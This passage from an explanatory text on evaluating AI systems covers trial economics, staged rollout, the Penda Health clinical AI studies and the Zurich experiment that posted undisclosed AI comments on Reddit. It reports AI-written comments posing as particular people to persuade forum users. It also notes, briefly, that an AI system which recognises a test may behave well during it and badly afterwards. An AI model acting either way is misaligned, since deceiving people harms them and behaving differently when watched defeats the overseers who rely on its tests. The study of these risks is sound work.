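Whether to run the trial also depends on how likely the ministry initially thinks the tutor is to work. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model by McCardle in which the best policy is to adopt a technology above one level of expected benefit, reject it below another, and gather information in between. With an $8 million loss, the ministry should run the trial if it thinks the tutor has between a 29% and a 58% chance of working. An estimate of 60% is just outside that range, so slight overconfidence would be enough to make the ministry skip a trial it should run.

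Trials are also easier to justify when more people will use the program. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* multiplies the value of the information per patient by the number of patients who could benefit. The same trial would be worth $3.68 million to a ministry with twice as many pupils, and so twice as much to gain or lose, and that ministry should run it.

Waiting for the result also has a cost. Suppose the tutor's gains or losses build up evenly over five years and the trial takes the first year. The ministry then gets only four fifths of the $4.64 million, and the trial's value falls from $1.84 million to $0.91 million. A quick, less accurate test may be the better choice, since one that takes a few weeks and costs $0.3 million, with 70% power and a 15% false positive rate, adds $0.92 million. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* includes the cost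 of delay in this way for toxicity tests of chemicals.

The ministry could also let schools outside the trial use the tutor while the trial runs. Health economists call this *approval with research*. The alternative is *only in research*, where the ministry waits for the results before deciding on wider use. With a possible loss of $8 million, a year of early use is worth $0.56 million on average, which raises the trial's value to $1.47 million. With a possible loss of $20 million, the same year would cost $0.4 million on average, so the ministry should wait. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* presents a design in which the decision to collect more data takes into account what people outside the trial gain or lose.

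*Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* gives other reasons to wait, including high upfront costs, a decision that would be hard to reverse, and the risk that approval makes further research harder. METR had a similar difficulty with its research when developers who were used to AI no longer wanted to work without it.

### Exposing people in stages

A trial may be well worth its cost and still be too dangerous to start. If a chatbot tells patients what dose of a drug to take, nobody should begin by giving it to a thousand of them. *Staged exposure* starts where mistakes can't hurt anyone, then gives the program more users and more freedom only if the results so far are acceptable. Researchers write a stopping rule for each stage in advance, so that they can't explain away bad results later. Here is an invented plan for the chatbot:

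| Stage | Who is exposed | What it can reveal | Stopping rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written scenarios | Nobody | Dangerous answers to questions the researchers thought of | Any overdose advice in 1,000 cases |
| Supervised use | 100 patients, with a pharmacist approving every reply | Errors on questions that patients really ask | Three or more serious errors |
| Limited release | 1,000 patients, with follow-up calls | What patients do with the advice | Any serious harm that reviewers trace to the chatbot |

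The rule for supervised use has about an 88% chance of stopping a chatbot that makes serious errors in 5% of cases, and about an 8% chance of stopping one that makes them in 1% of cases. Even if *n* cases contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so 1,000 clean scenarios are compatible with three dangerous answers in every thousand.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested its AI Consult tool in stages like these. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but makes all the decisions. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship.

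*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda checked its tool in stages. Penda first released a version that gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, and its quality team audited 100 random cases. The team found no harmful advice in the 99 cases it could assess, a result still consistent with harmful advice in about 3% of cases. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically, and staff tried to make it fail before any clinician used it with patients.

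From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in *shadow mode*, recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. Staff reviewed every case in which a patient had an adverse event. In the first month, the tool's advice often arrived too late because many clinicians were using it at once. Earlier tests had missed this fault, and Penda had to rewrite the software. Clinicians also ignored many red alerts, so managers began coaching them.

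The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients had follow-up data. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Ratings by GPT-4.1 showed reductions of 19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors, both larger than the physicians' ratings showed.

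### The randomised trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the tool improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and analysed data from 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinical officer had been assigned the tool. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

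Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction changed because the arms were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 AI patients and 401 control patients, while another contributed 90 and 585. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the decrease appears only after adjustment. The trial shows that a large effect in either direction is unlikely, but not whether there is a small benefit.

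Clinicians with AI wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as those of clinicians without it. But they could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the AI's writing and not better care. The two groups showed no clear difference in how well they prescribed antibiotics or treated high blood pressure.

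The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. They thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. The advice was good in at least 634 of those, so the clinicians' usual mistake was failing to follow good advice. Supervised use therefore tests how clinicians respond to the program's advice as well as the advice itself.

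Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients per arm. This figure comes from the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial and includes the allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for patients who share a clinician. The team estimated that it would need more than 100,000 patients for rarer events such as hospitalisation and death, and decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

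The value of information helps explain why stopping there could be reasonable. The AI cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. A clinic might keep the tool at that price even if it didn't improve health, in which case proof of a small benefit wouldn't change the decision. Evidence of a rare, serious harm would change it, but the trial was too small to provide that. The 4 cents doesn't include the cost of coaching staff and maintaining the software.

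### When people have not agreed to take part

Each patient in the randomised trial gave written consent after hearing that AI might assist the clinician. The 2025 Penda study relied on a general form that allowed research on patients' records, and an ethics committee decided this was enough. Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask for consent when they tested AI persuasion on Reddit.

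Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes three versions of the AI. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from past posts. The third had been trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 replies to each post, and an LLM judge picked the one to publish.

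The AI given only the post earned deltas for 17% of its comments, the personalised AI for 18%, the specially trained AI for 9% and humans for 3%.

The accounts often posed as particular kinds of people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

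The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The committee's advice wasn't binding. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

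The moderators filed a complaint, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the researchers said the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

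The deception didn't even produce a clean comparison with people. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, but none to a human-written reply. The 3% covers ordinary comments by anyone, while each AI comment was selected as the best of 16. The researchers also dropped deleted posts, which left 478 of 1,061. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not accounting for bots, trolls and deleted posts. The randomised comparison between versions of the AI found no detectable benefit from profiling people, which was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment.

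Other researchers have studied persuasion with participants' consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part in a study but weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and participants exposed to false claims received a corrective debriefing before leaving. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, without posting anything.

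The Zurich team reasonably objected to such methods because paid participants know that researchers are watching them, and may change their minds more or less easily than people arguing online in their own time. Requiring consent can therefore reduce external validity. But the forum's moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, so the team had an alternative that it didn't try.

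### When the real outcome would be a catastrophe

Participants' consent doesn't make a trial ethical if success would be a disaster. Nobody can ethically let beginners try to make a biological weapon to test whether AI helps them. Researchers instead use a harmless *substitute task* that needs similar skills, as Active Site did with its laboratory tasks. They have to make several assumptions to reason from the substitute to the real danger.

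Researchers who use a substitute task must assume that it is hard for the same reasons as the real one. If the main obstacle to making a weapon is obtaining materials, they will learn little about that obstacle from a laboratory exercise with everything supplied. They also need participants who resemble the people they are worried about. Results from a student who gives up after eight weeks are weak evidence of what a determined group could do with money and years to work. The AI must also behave the same way in the substitute task as in the real one. Researchers who turn off a model's safety filters learn what it could contribute without them, which isn't necessarily what a member of the public could get from it.

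If a substitute for the full trial covers only one part of the job, evaluators also need to know how AI affects the other parts. Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises the chance on one step to 80%, the total rises only to 5%. If it does so on every step, the total rises to 33%. A trial of a single step can't distinguish between these cases.

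How much researchers can learn from a substitute task depends on whether it is easier or harder than the real one. If people with AI fail at a substitute that is clearly easier, they would probably fail at the real task too, but if they succeed, the real task may still be beyond them. When the substitute is harder, success is alarming, and researchers learn little from failure.

Even if none of 100 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. That may be acceptable if only ten people will ever attempt the task, but not if thousands might. When the possible loss is large enough, as in the last row of the ministry's table, a trial with ordinary error rates can't justify taking the risk.

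Substitute tasks can also test whether an AI system would itself do something dangerous. Researchers can give the system a fake opportunity, such as a password that appears to unlock a company's servers, and see whether the system takes it. This works only if the system can't tell the opportunity is fake, because a system that recognises the test may behave well during it and badly afterwards.

### Whether to release before the trial

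People who want evidence from human trials first point out how often other evidence has misled. Bean and colleagues, whose chatbots did well when tested alone but badly with users, call for testing with real users before release. Nicholas Okumu, a doctor writing in Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, accepts that AI could help fill serious gaps in primary care but questions whether people are being honest about how far there is to go. In GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, published before the Penda trial had results, Mateen said that most diagnostic tools get stuck in pilot projects without proving their value. He didn't yet know whether the tool in the trial prevented treatment failures or deaths.

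The opposing argument is that waiting also harms people. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. OpenAI argues in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that model quality no longer limits progress, and that health care has been slow to use the models. OpenAI hasn't waited for proof of better outcomes before releasing a product. By October 2026, it was offering a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified US medical professionals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

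The harm from a delay depends on whether the program works. The randomised trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. If Penda's nearly half a million visits a year were all like those in the trial, a year without the tool would mean about 2,500 extra failures. But the trial's interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so a year's delay could mean anything from 6,500 extra failures to 500 fewer. The case for speed looks more certain when it is based on errors prevented in the notes rather than on treatment failures.

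Supporters of early release also argue that monitored use reveals things no earlier test can. Penda's experience supports them, since its staff found the slow replies and ignored alerts only after clinicians began using the tool with patients. Monitoring is good at catching faults like these and harms with an obvious cause, but it is bad at detecting a change in something that already happens often. If treatment failures rose from 2.0% to 2.2% after a release, staff couldn't tell whether the tool, a worse flu season or chance was responsible.

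However, a release can include a comparison group, as Penda's 2025 rollout did. If the program has passed the earlier stages and its harms are likely to be limited and reversible, this seems better than waiting for a separate trial or releasing to everyone. The harms of an AI tutor are usually limited and reversible because a school can stop using it and help pupils catch up. A chatbot that gives unsupervised advice on drug doses doesn't meet this condition, because monitoring may reveal an overdose only after a patient has taken it.
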